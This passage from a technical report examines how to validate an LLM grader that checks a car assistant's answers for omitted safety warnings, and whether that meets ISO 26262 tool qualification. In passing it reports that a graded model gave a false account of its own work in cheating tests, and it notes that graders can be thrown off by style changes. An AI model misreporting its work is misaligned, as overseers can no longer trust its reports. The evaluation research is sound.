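The result applies to the example grader, even though the assistant is not the stronger model in the usual sense. In the run of 20,000 transcripts, the assistant gives a sound answer 99% of the time, and the grader's verdict is right 97.9% of the time. With tuned prediction-powered inference and plenty of unlabelled transcripts, the number of labels needed is 1 − φ² times the number needed without a grader, where φ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. When φ is 0.52, 300 random labels plus the grader give an estimate as precise as about 410 random labels alone.

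Reusing error rates from an older version can save more labels than this, because the invariance assumption replaces labels on the new version. If the assumption is wrong, the carmaker's estimate will be biased, even if it is precise.

### Evidence on new tasks and styles

Agreement measured on general questions may not carry over to specialist ones. Szymanski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, asked experts in dietetics and mental health which of two answers they preferred. Graders agreed with the experts 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, where guessing would give 50%. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 reached 85% agreement on general questions. The two studies used different questions, answers and people, and the 85% excludes ties, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of expertise alone. The difference is still large enough that a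 developer shouldn't quote the 85% for a medical assistant.

Changing only the style of the answers is a cleaner test, because the content and the human labels stay the same. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) did this with graders that check answers for harmful content, and found that a change in style raised the miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points on the same dataset. If the example grader's miss rate rose that much, its sensitivity would fall from 90% to 66%, and it would miss 68 of 200 omissions instead of 20. Ordinary updates to an assistant often change its style. A carmaker might ask for shorter answers or a friendlier tone without considering that this could affect the safety test.

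*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) finds that strong graders are vulnerable to several of 12 kinds of bias. A grader may therefore seem reliable until a new assistant writes in a way that triggers one of them.

The same type of fault can be harder to catch when it comes from a different source. In Mohammadi's tests, the step-checking grader caught 88% of seeded faults in which an agent stopped too early, but 46% of those a real model made itself, though there were only 13 of these real faults.

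Evidence on other languages is harder to interpret. The graders in the Brazilian exam study *BLUEX v2* were too lenient, but without the same answers in English, we can't tell how much of this was due to the language. A carmaker that sells in Brazil and an English-speaking country could cheaply test the effect of language on its own grader by translating its labelled transcripts and warnings into Portuguese, having a Portuguese speaker check that each label still applies, and running the grader on both versions.

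### Replacing the grader's model

A new grader has new error rates, and they can differ a lot even if overall agreement doesn't. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, described each grader with two numbers. One is the probability that it applies the standard correctly. The other is the probability that it answers "correct" in the remaining cases, which they call its leniency. Multiplying these probabilities out gives the error rates:

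| Grader | Agreement with people, corrected for chance | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.65 | 6% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.69 | 34% | 0.3% |

A developer who replaced JudgeLM-7B with Llama-2-70B for its slightly higher agreement with human labels would get a grader that accepts more than five times as many wrong answers. Both models are old, but newer graders could differ in the same way.

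A model's general ability isn't a reliable guide to how well it grades. Jain and colleagues found that a high rank on Chatbot Arena didn't predict how well a model caught invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but also rejected 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other model.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested newer models on a task with no checkable answer: choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

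The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models' agreement rates were all within the range that guessing could produce. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval for Fable 5 is roughly 50% to 70%.

The human figure of 77% needs some care. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with colleagues who had rated the same ones only 53% of the time. Replying to a comment on *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. The 77% also comes from comparing scores by different researchers. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

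Newer models haven't closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, even though models had improved enormously in mathematics and programming over the same months. Judging research proposals is very different from checking an answer for a missing warning, so these scores don't predict how well a new model would grade for the carmaker. They do show that a developer can't assume a newer model is a better grader.

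*TASTE* also shows why an overall figure needs a breakdown. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If that figure and the overall one come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. Baig and colleagues trace this partly to models rewarding the proposal that best answered the prompt, which was against the rubric. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Settings mattered too, since Fable 5 scored only 48% at its lowest reasoning effort.

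### Holding out whole models and tasks

A random split of labelled transcripts can't show whether the grader's error rates hold for new models or tasks, because every model and topic ends up in both halves. Suppose the carmaker has labelled 100 omissions from each of four versions of its assistant, and the grader caught 90, 88, 92 and 70 of them. The grader's sensitivity would be about 85% in each half, so it would look stable.

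To test transfer, the carmaker should leave out one version at a time, estimate the sensitivity from the other three and compare it with the result on the version it left out:

| Version left out | Sensitivity on the other three | Sensitivity on the version left out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 90% |
| B | 84% | 88% |
| C | 83% | 92% |
| D | 90% | 70% |

The grader does worse on version D by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 30. The next step is to read the 30 omissions that the grader missed there and find out what changed. If version D is the first to give weakened warnings, later versions will probably give them too, and an average over all four versions would overstate how well the grader does on them.

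The grader also needs to be tested on topics that weren't used to develop its prompt. The carmaker could develop the prompt on warnings about cruise control and charging, then test it on warnings about child seats and towing. In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' preferences from one group of prompts and tested them on another. The examples helped some models but not others. In their explanations, the models often relied on shortcuts that have little to do with the quality of a new proposal, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

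A grader might grade accurately when only the version or only the topic is new, yet fail when both are. If the carmaker plans to use the grader in that situation, it should also hold out combinations of new version and new topic, such as version D's answers about towing.

If the developers adjust the grader after seeing the results for version D, they will need a version E to find out whether the adjustments carry over.

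The number of models limits what such a test can establish, however many transcripts each one contributes. Suppose the old error rates had held on all six models in a study like the one in Singapore. Even if those six were a random sample of future models, the rates could still fail on up to 39% of future models, at 95% confidence. With three models, the limit is 63%. Versions of one company's assistant are more alike than randomly selected models, so it is more plausible that error rates hold from one version to the next. For the same reason, success on several small updates is weak evidence that the rates would hold after a switch to a different supplier.

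### Labelling a small sample for each new version

The carmaker can't postpone every release until it has another 100 omissions, but it needs far fewer to detect a large fall in sensitivity. Suppose experts find 20 omissions by the new version, without using the grader's flags, and the carmaker decides in advance to investigate if the grader catches 15 or fewer. A grader whose sensitivity is still 90% will fail this check about 4% of the time, while one whose sensitivity has fallen to 60% will fail it 95% of the time.

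The check is much less likely to detect smaller drops in sensitivity. A grader with a sensitivity of 80% would fail it only 37% of the time, and the carmaker would need about 130 omissions to detect that drop as reliably as a larger one. Passing also doesn't confirm that the grader still has its earlier sensitivity, because if it catches 18 of 20 omissions, the exact confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%.

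If one in ten transcripts about features with a warning contains an omission, experts have to read about 200 to find 20, which takes ten hours. If a better assistant omits the warning in only one of every hundred, they have to read about 2,000, which takes 100 hours. In that case the carmaker could start with seeded omissions, which would at least show whether the new version's style makes the grader less accurate.

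Checking specificity takes few extra labels if engineers already read every flag and count the false alarms. With fresh labels alone, experts would have to read nearly 400 sound answers to distinguish a specificity of 98% from one of 95%.

The carmaker can choose the sample size by working out how far sensitivity could fall before its conclusion changes. In the run of 20,000 transcripts, the 180 confirmed omissions imply a rate of 1.0% if sensitivity is still 90%. Suppose the carmaker accepts a rate of up to 1.5%, or 300 omissions. Since 180 is 60% of 300, the rate is within the limit as long as sensitivity is at least 60%. A grader with a sensitivity below 60% would catch 16 or more of 20 omissions at most about 5% of the time, so a small sample is enough. If the limit were 1.1%, the conclusion would fail if sensitivity fell below about 82%, and 20 omissions would be far too few.

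If the carmaker only wants the failure rate, it can also label a random sample of each new version's outputs and use tuned prediction-powered inference, which doesn't require the grader's earlier error rates to still hold.

### Deciding when to validate again

The carmaker should write down which changes require a new check before any of them happens. When a release is due, it is easy to argue that a change is too small to matter. A reasonable list for the example grader might be:

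| Change | What may no longer hold | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt, reasoning effort, temperature or cut-off for the grader | Both error rates | Run the new grader on all existing labelled transcripts and compare each kind of error |
| New model or prompt for the assistant | Mainly sensitivity | Find about 20 fresh omissions, or more if the conclusion depends on it |
| New vehicle or manual | Both error rates, for the new warnings | Label omissions and sound answers about those warnings |
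| New language, or spoken instead of written answers | Both error rates | Build a separate reference set |
| New definition of an omission | The labels as well as the error rates | Recheck the affected labels, then run the grader again |

Replacing the grader is the cheapest of these changes to check, because the human labels already exist. At the price Sorokin and colleagues reported for GPT-4o-mini, 300 verdicts would cost about 6 cents. The carmaker should compare the two graders transcript by transcript, because each could miss 10 of the 100 omissions with no overlap. The new grader would then let through a kind of fault that the old one caught.

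A supplier may update a hosted model under the same name without announcing it, or drivers may start asking about different things after the first snowfall. To detect a change in the grader, the carmaker can rerun it every month on a fixed set of transcripts and count how many verdicts differ from last time. This check doesn't detect changes in the assistant or its users, because the transcripts stay the same.

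The carmaker can watch for changes in the assistant or its users by monitoring the live results. In a run of 20,000, chance alone moves the flag rate of 2.9% by up to about a quarter of a percentage point either way. Engineers should investigate any larger change, even a fall that looks like good news. They should also track the share of flags they confirm, normally about 31%, and the number of malformed or missing verdicts. If a customer complaint or a road test reveals an omission that the grader passed, someone should look for similar cases straight away, since there may be many more.

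If a check fails, the carmaker shouldn't just put the new estimate into the correction formula. A grader that caught 12 of 20 omissions could have a sensitivity between 36% and 81%, so the 180 confirmed omissions would imply a total between about 220 and 500. Until experts have labelled a larger sample, the carmaker can still use the grader to decide which transcripts to read first, but it should treat the ones the grader passed as unchecked.

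## Would such a study meet the ISO 26262 tool validation method?

A carmaker that has followed all the steps so far has an agreement figure, error rates with intervals, an explanation for each of the 14 disagreements, tests with abnormal inputs, and a list of changes that call for a new check. Whether this amounts to tool validation under subclause 11.4.9 depends on how the carmaker uses the grader. It also depends on whether a tool can pass validation when its testers know that it misses one fault in ten, a question engineers could answer either way.

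### Vehicle functions and general AI models

ISO 26262 can apply directly to a grader if the assistant is part of a vehicle function with an ASIL and the carmaker relies on the grader's verdicts in testing that the standard requires. The grader in the worked example would then be a TCL3 tool, because nobody reads the transcripts it passes.

Developers of general-purpose AI models may use a grader in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ISO 26262 doesn't cover chatbots or coding agents, so clause 11 is only a point of comparison for these developers. They have no ASIL from a hazard analysis and no assessor expecting a qualification report. They can still ask the questions in clause 11, but the answers are harder to find. An engineer can look up a missing warning in a car manual but has no manual that defines deception. The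 graded model may also give a false account of its own work, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the cheating tests, and a compiler's test suite doesn't have to cover that problem.

Rules for AI tools are being drafted. According to BSI, the scope of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI, includes using AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions". ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety applications, lists an appendix in the draft on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix could give the carmaker more specific guidance than clause 11. For most general-purpose models, it would be another standard for comparison, since an ordinary chatbot isn't a safety-related function in this sense.

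### The demands one by one

The table compares a typical published study of a grader, and a good one, with the requirements of clause 11. The last column lists what even a good study would usually lack.

| Demand | Typical study | Good study | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and configuration | Model name, often the prompt | Exact version, prompt, settings, cut-off and surrounding code, logged with each verdict | Control over updates to a hosted model |
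| Use case | A benchmark or a type of task | The decision that depends on the verdicts, and which outputs people will read | TI, TD, TCL and the highest ASIL |
| Specified requirements | A rubric for the grader, but no requirement on its performance | A definition of each fault, a rule for borderline cases, and a minimum sensitivity set before the test | A reason why the tolerated miss rate is safe |
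| Validation evidence | Accuracy, F1 or kappa against a few experts | A confusion matrix with intervals, on fresh items and on versions held out from development | Criteria for when the tests cover the use case |
| Malfunction analysis | A few examples of errors | A cause for every disagreement, seeded faults, and miss rates by severity | The effect of each failure on the vehicle, and a tested measure against it |
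| Anomalous conditions | At most a count of malformed verdicts | Tests with truncated, empty, overlong and manipulative inputs | The same tests in the user's own environment |
| Report and review | A paper | Frozen plan, raw verdicts, known failures and limits on use | An independent review of the actual use |

Researchers report agreement statistics most readily, but results for graders in general don't show how well a particular grader agrees with humans. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong alignment with experts in many settings, but also that reliability varies substantially with the task, the rubric and the model. A carmaker therefore can't cite such a review as validation evidence for its own rubric.

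Ghafouri's study of medical graders comes close to the "good" column in several rows. It measures misses separately for the faults with the highest potential harm and checks whether repeated judgements agree. Its intervals come from resampling the 162 tasks 10,000 times, keeping all the records from each task together. But a carmaker qualifying one grader for one use would need to set a tolerated miss rate, which Ghafouri didn't need because the study compared graders.

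A good average also can't make up for failing to test for a kind of fault. In MedJUDGE, Li and colleagues' framework for medical graders, evaluators first check that the grader agrees with experts and then test five dimensions of safety, because a grader can score consistently and still be biased or favour models from its own family. In risk tiers B and C, a grader can't be deployed while any critical dimension remains untested. Under a similar rule, a reference set with only three late warnings would keep the example grader from being deployed, whatever its overall sensitivity.

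Wildmoser's process includes verifying and validating the test suite before engineers apply it to the tool. The carmaker could do this by running the whole procedure on a dummy program that marks every transcript as a pass, and confirming that the dummy fails. This check is not trivial, because the same dummy can pass the alternative annotator test when faults are rare.

The identity row is the hardest to satisfy for a grader that runs on a supplier's servers. LHP's *AI in Safety-Critical Engineering*, an engineering consultancy's article, treats a new model version as a configuration change and warns that a prompt qualified with one version isn't automatically qualified with the next. The makers of Ferrocene, a Rust compiler qualified up to ASIL D, left Rust's usual build tool unqualified. Ferrous Systems' *What is Ferrocene?* explains that a tool that "touches the Internet" is hard to qualify.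 A hosted grader uses the Internet for every verdict. The carmaker could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but it would have to repeat the validation with that model.

### The strict reading: critical failures must not occur

In Wildmoser's tutorial, tool validation aims to show by systematic testing that potential failures without a high probability of detection "do not occur". For the example grader, passing an answer that omits a warning is such a failure, because no later step would catch it. This failure occurred 10 times in 100. On this reading, the carmaker has carried out a validation and the grader has failed it.

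The standard's stated purpose for qualification supports this view. Bagnara quotes the 2018 edition, under which qualification creates evidence that "the user can rely on the correct functioning of a software tool". An engineer who files 19,424 passed transcripts while expecting about 20 of them to contain omissions isn't relying on correct functioning in the ordinary sense. Bagnara also points out that the requirements on a MISRA checker increase if its results are used to justify dropping other tests, and a carmaker drops such a test when it stops reading the passed transcripts.

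Nobody could meet the strict reading if it required proof that a failure never happens, because even a grader that catches 300 of 300 omissions may still miss up to 1% of omissions. Wildmoser's aim is more modest. The engineers restrict the tool to the constructs people use, set end criteria and look for failures within those limits. In effect, an adequate test suite must not trigger any critical failure that remains unexplained or unavoidable. A compiler can meet that standard, but the example grader doesn't, because the carmaker has already seen the failure ten times.

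### The statistical reading: the requirement can include an error rate

The carmaker could instead write the tolerated error rate into the specification, for example by requiring the grader to flag at least 80% of answers that omit an applicable warning. The grader caught 90 of 100 such answers and the interval starts at 82%, so it complies. If the requirement were 90%, the grader would have to catch 96 of 100 for the whole interval to lie above 90%. A grader with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would do that only about 2% of the time.

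Clause 11 appears to set no maximum error rate that would rule this out. Bagnara and Wildmoser go through its demands in detail without giving one, and Wildmoser leaves even the number and size of random tests to the engineers. *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)* (Guo, 2022), a chipmaker's article on tools for machine learning, also describes the classes and methods without giving an error threshold. The carmaker therefore has to justify whatever rate it picks, including 10%.

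Engineers already rely on approximate agreement when they replace hardware tests with simulation. Guo describes an *equivalence study*, which shows that a simulator is close enough to the real hardware for part of the validation to run on the simulator. Comparing a grader with experts follows the same logic, except that experts can overlook a warning too, whereas the hardware's behaviour is the right answer by definition because the hardware is what goes into the car.

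Another way to set the tolerance, suggested by a railway standard, is to compare the grader with the manual process it would replace. Bagnara quotes EN 50128, which lets a tool replace manual work if there is an argument for the integrity of its output and the replacement doesn't lower the integrity level of the software. The example grader is about as good as a single expert who would overlook one omission in ten. It is about ten times worse than two such experts reading every transcript independently, who would together overlook only one in a hundred.

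Specifying only a rate, such as "at least 80%", creates a serious problem because no single verdict can depart from it. A missed omission is then no longer a malfunction, and nobody has to analyse it. The carmaker could even argue that the grader has no malfunctions that leave errors undetected, rate it TI1 and skip qualification. But a tool isn't exempt from the clause just because its specification allows it to miss faults.

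The carmaker can avoid this by separating the requirement on each verdict from the acceptance criterion for the test. The requirement is still that the grader flags every answer that omits an applicable warning, so every miss is a malfunction that engineers have to explain. The acceptance criterion, fixed before the test, sets a limit on how many such malfunctions are tolerable for the use.

The sensitivity the grader needs depends on what the carmaker wants to claim. If the claim is that the assistant omits a warning in at most 1.5% of conversations, even a sensitivity of 60% would be enough, because the carmaker can correct for the grader's known miss rate.

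Suppose instead that the carmaker wants to claim that there is no warning the assistant always leaves out, but it always leaves out the one about child seats. Three conversations in the run concern child seats, and the grader needs to catch the omission in only one of them for an engineer to discover the fault. If the grader misses one omission in ten at random, it will miss all three 0.1% of the time. If it always misses the omission of two particular warnings out of 20 and catches the rest, there is a 10% chance that the child-seat warning is one of the two, and more conversations wouldn't reduce that chance. A sensitivity of 90% can therefore be ample or inadequate, depending on whether the errors are independent.

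### How qualified compilers live with known defects

Qualified tools do have known critical failures, which makes the strict reading less convincing. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 26262* explains that the standard requires a confidence assessment because tools may be imperfect. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Compliance with ISO 26262* (Bagnara, 2020) lists a tool's known malfunctions among the information a user needs when planning, together with safeguards, ways of avoiding them or workarounds.

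Arm (2025) publishes such a list for a compiler package intended for safety work. The January 2025 edition has 101 pages and includes 55 "translation faults" in the qualified components alone. Each entry gives the conditions that must all hold for the defect to appear, so a developer avoids it by inspecting the source code and compiler options to make sure at least one doesn't hold. Arm offers the list to safety managers for use in the planning step of clause 11. Ferrocene's subscribers also get a list of known problems.

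TASKING, another compiler maker, ranks its known defects from 1 to 4 by how critical they are and whether a mitigation exists. Level 4 defects have no mitigation and could make the user's software malfunction. TASKING lowers the level when it finds a mitigation. The closest counterpart to a grader's miss is a MISRA violation that the tool fails to report, which is level 3. TASKING defines a *partial mitigation* as one that could meet the safety requirements but may take a lot of checking to apply everywhere. Reading thousands of passed transcripts would fit that description. At levels 2 to 4, the user is still responsible for making sure the defect doesn't affect the product.

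So a known failure doesn't disqualify a tool by itself. But this helps the carmaker less than it might seem, because the compiler makers can say when most of these failures will occur. An engineer couldn't act on an entry like "The grader misses 10% of omissions" because it gives no conditions to check.

### Whether a rubric can serve as a specification

The definition of the C language determines what counts as a malfunction in a C compiler. A grader has only its rubric, and many rubrics are too vague to determine whether a given grade is a malfunction.

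*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem with a mock-up of a clinic that assesses patients before surgery. One language model plays the anaesthetist and writes a summary of the patient's risks. Others play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own. A grader then compares the anaesthetist's summary with each specialist's and gives a score out of 100. Coverage of the specialist's risks counts for 30% of the score, critical items for 30%, correctness and specificity for 20%, and priorities and recommended actions for 10% each.

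Parts of the score have no definite meaning, although it looks precise. The prompt doesn't specify how much to "penalise" inaccuracies or define what makes a statement "factually supported". Even coverage, a simple fraction, depends on the grader treating "SpO<sub>2</sub>" and "arterial oxygen saturation" as the same thing. When the researchers asked the model how it calculated coverage, it gave a formula that wasn't in the prompt it had written. Clegg and colleagues conclude that a model's explanation of its score isn't evidence of how it reached the score. They would accept a calculation by ordinary program code, because engineers can trace it.

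The weighted total can also stay high despite a dangerous omission. If the anaesthetist's summary leaves out one critical item, the grader caps the critical-items part at 0.4, but the total could still be as high as 82. The designers therefore added a second cap, which limits the total to 69 and sends the case to a person. Neither cap works if the specialist's summary leaves out the same item, because the two summaries then agree and the score may be excellent. One such item is earlier treatment with bleomycin, a cancer drug that can make high oxygen levels dangerous years later.

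The example grader has a better starting point because it gives one verdict on one question and the manual lists the warnings. The carmaker could tighten the rubric so that an answer counts as sound only if it names the danger and the condition in which it arises, and gives both before the step they concern. To test whether the rubric is precise enough to be a specification, the carmaker can have two experts who have not discussed the cases apply it to new transcripts. If they often disagree, the specification is unfinished, however well the grader performs.

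A rubric can have a few gaps and still serve as a specification. The definition of C has gaps too, and engineers deal with them by recording the compiler's choices in the configuration. The carmaker could likewise record how to handle the 10 transcripts that might reasonably take either label, for instance by having the grader send such cases to a person. But if the carmaker can only find out whether "take extra care in the rain" is a warning by asking the experts again, then the specification is the experts' judgment rather than the rubric, and other experts may judge differently.

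### Whether users can predict the misses and avoid them

The carmaker read the disagreements and found seven genuine misses, in three groups: weakened warnings, warnings about a different fault, and warnings that came too late. These resemble the entries in Arm's list, but a developer can tell whether a program contains the construct that triggers a compiler defect without compiling it. Finding a weakened warning requires someone to read the answer and compare it with the manual, which is the task the grader is meant to do.

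The carmaker can use a known weakness only if something simpler than the grader can recognise what triggers it. Ordinary code can detect long transcripts, languages the tests didn't cover, failed lookups in the manual and topics on which the grader has done badly, and send those transcripts to a person. It can also search an answer for the key terms of the warning. Suppose such a search sends 5% of the 19,424 passed transcripts to engineers, who take 49 hours to read them and find 12 of the 20 missed omissions. The grader and the search together would then have caught 192 of the 200 omissions, or 96%. The carmaker would have to validate the combination on fresh transcripts, just as it did the grader.

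The other eight omissions would remain, and nobody could say in advance where they were. Verdicts that change from run to run make this worse, because the grader may later misjudge even a transcript it judged correctly in the test. Arm lists "determinism faults" as a safety-related category of defect, so compiler users evidently expect the same input to give the same output.

The comparison with compilers supports the case for the grader only up to this point. Engineers can treat some of the grader's misses as known defects with workarounds, but for the rest they have only a rate, and the safety argument has to hold at that rate. This position is sounder than either reading taken literally, but clause 11 doesn't state it explicitly, and an assessor could reject it.

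### What safety engineers have written about AI tools

Engineers who have written about qualifying AI tools mostly look for ways to avoid relying on a language model's judgement alone. In *Culture Clashes*, an SAE World Congress paper, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by the model's autonomy, the impact of its use and how observable its output is. They call this the IAO taxonomy in the German abstract of a later, extended talk. Impact resembles ISO 26262's tool impact (TI) and observability relates to its tool error detection (TD), but autonomy has no direct counterpart in either class. By these measures the example grader is a risky use, because its passes take effect without review and a wrong pass looks the same as a right one.

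Thomas and Wagner see substantial benefits in such tools, but also a significant source of development risk if engineers use them without safeguards. They discuss over-reliance and unwarranted rejection as errors of trust. Unwarranted rejection matters here because a carmaker does not make a car safer by rejecting a grader that misses 10% of omissions and then giving the job to one tired engineer who misses 15%.

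In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Slotosch (2025) proposes using AI tools throughout automotive software development, including reviews. Conventional measures such as static analysis and code coverage would check the AI tools' output, so that few human interventions remain. Slotosch describes the concept as mainly theoretical and without practical experience. The concept is also hard to extend to the example grader, because static analysis relies on the formal language of program code, and the only equivalent check for an answer about cruise control is a search for key terms.

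Slotosch co-founded Validas, which puts AI verification tools in TCL3. Validas sells qualification services, and its article on high-risk AI invites readers to book a consultation, so it has a financial interest in that rating. The example grader's TI and TD classes are enough to put it in TCL3. The Validas article is unclear about where a grader belongs among the usage levels of ISO/TR 5469, an earlier technical report on AI and functional safety. The article assigns AI that helps develop or verify systems to levels B1 and B2, but gives testing as an example of level C, which covers indirect effects on safety.

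LHP, which also sells engineering services, is stricter. It advises companies to keep AI out of verification unless they have independently qualified the verification activity, and warns that an assessor will reject AI-generated tests of AI-generated code. Guo is more optimistic about lowering the confidence level. In Guo's example, a tool that trains an image classifier moves from TD3 to TD1 when engineers use far more than 500 training images and 500 test images, because a larger test is more likely to expose errors. For a grader, more transcripts help only if its misses are not concentrated on the same few warnings.

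Researchers with no service to sell also want people involved. Clegg and colleagues, at the University of York and a hospital in Bradford, propose human review of critical judgements when several evaluators disagree. They acknowledge that this doesn't solve the problem of omissions, since evaluators that miss the same thing will agree. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025) uses a formal hazard analysis and also recommends careful human oversight, along with validation practices and training for engineers.

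Di Miscio and Saracino at NVIDIA come closest to a worked case, but they avoid the dispute because they expect their requirements-review tool to be classified as TCL1. They suggest stating in the safety argument that human review, augmented by the tool's analysis, validates the quality of the requirements. A carmaker could not truthfully make the same claim about transcripts if no human reads them.

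### The verdict on the example grader

The confusion matrix alone would not be enough for the example grader to meet subclause 11.4.9 at any ASIL. The matrix is evidence about only one of the subclause's three requirements and doesn't cover the consequences of malfunctions or anomalous conditions.

With all the evidence from the earlier steps, whether such a study would meet the validation method depends on the ASIL, because fewer misses are acceptable in the safety argument when the consequences are worse. Clause 11's validation requirements don't seem to get stricter as the ASIL rises, since Bagnara and Wildmoser describe the same requirements throughout.

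At **ASIL A or B**, the carmaker has a reasonable case for qualifying the grader with constraints. Wildmoser has a status for this, "yellow", between tools that anyone can use freely and tools that nobody can use safely. The constraints would be substantial:

- The carmaker uses the verdicts to estimate how often the assistant omits a warning, and doesn't claim that any single passed transcript is sound.
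- The estimate allows for a sensitivity as low as 82%, or lower if the omissions in the test involved only a few warnings.
- The grader judges only the warnings, languages and assistant versions that the tests covered.
- People read every flag, every abstention and every transcript that a simple program recognises as a known weak spot.

The carmaker would also need its rationale for choosing validation at these levels, and an assessor who takes the strict reading might still refuse.

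At ASIL C or D, the grader should not qualify as the only check on the transcripts it passes. Its miss rate could be as high as 18%, and users can't predict enough of the misses to avoid them.

The carmaker could still use the grader alongside people. Suppose warnings about the most severe dangers come up in 2% of conversations, or 400 of the 20,000. One engineer can read all 400 in 20 hours. If the engineer and the grader each miss one omission in ten, independently, both will miss the same omission one time in a hundred. To keep their errors independent, the engineer should read each transcript before seeing the grader's verdict.

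For a general AI model, the severity of possible harm takes the place of the ASIL. A grader that misses one fault in ten may be good enough to measure how often a model gives sloppy answers. It would be poor support for a claim that a model never gives seriously dangerous help, since a single transcript it missed could disprove that claim.

Several developments would change the verdict:

| Development | Effect |
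|---|---|
| People read every passed transcript | The grader can drop to TCL1 and needs no qualification |
| The grader catches 300 of 300 new omissions of severe warnings | The miss rate for the kinds tested is probably below 1%, which makes a case at ASIL C much stronger |
| Experts can't apply the rubric consistently | The grader fails at every ASIL, because it has no usable specification |
| Verdicts on the same transcript vary between runs | The carmaker has to fix a rule, such as flagging if any of three runs flags, and validate that rule |
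| The supplier updates the hosted model | The qualification lapses until the carmaker has repeated the tests |
| Several releases pass without a complaint about a missed warning | Confidence from use grows only slightly, because drivers rarely notice a warning they never received |
| A new standard accepts tolerated error rates for AI tools | The main doubt at ASIL A and B disappears, but the miss rate is still too high for D |

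The test with 300 omissions is feasible, but if the assistant omits one severe warning in ten, experts have to read about 3,000 conversations, which takes 150 hours. A run of 20,000 conversations contains only 400 on those topics, so most of the 3,000 would have to come from questions that the carmaker writes or generates for the test.
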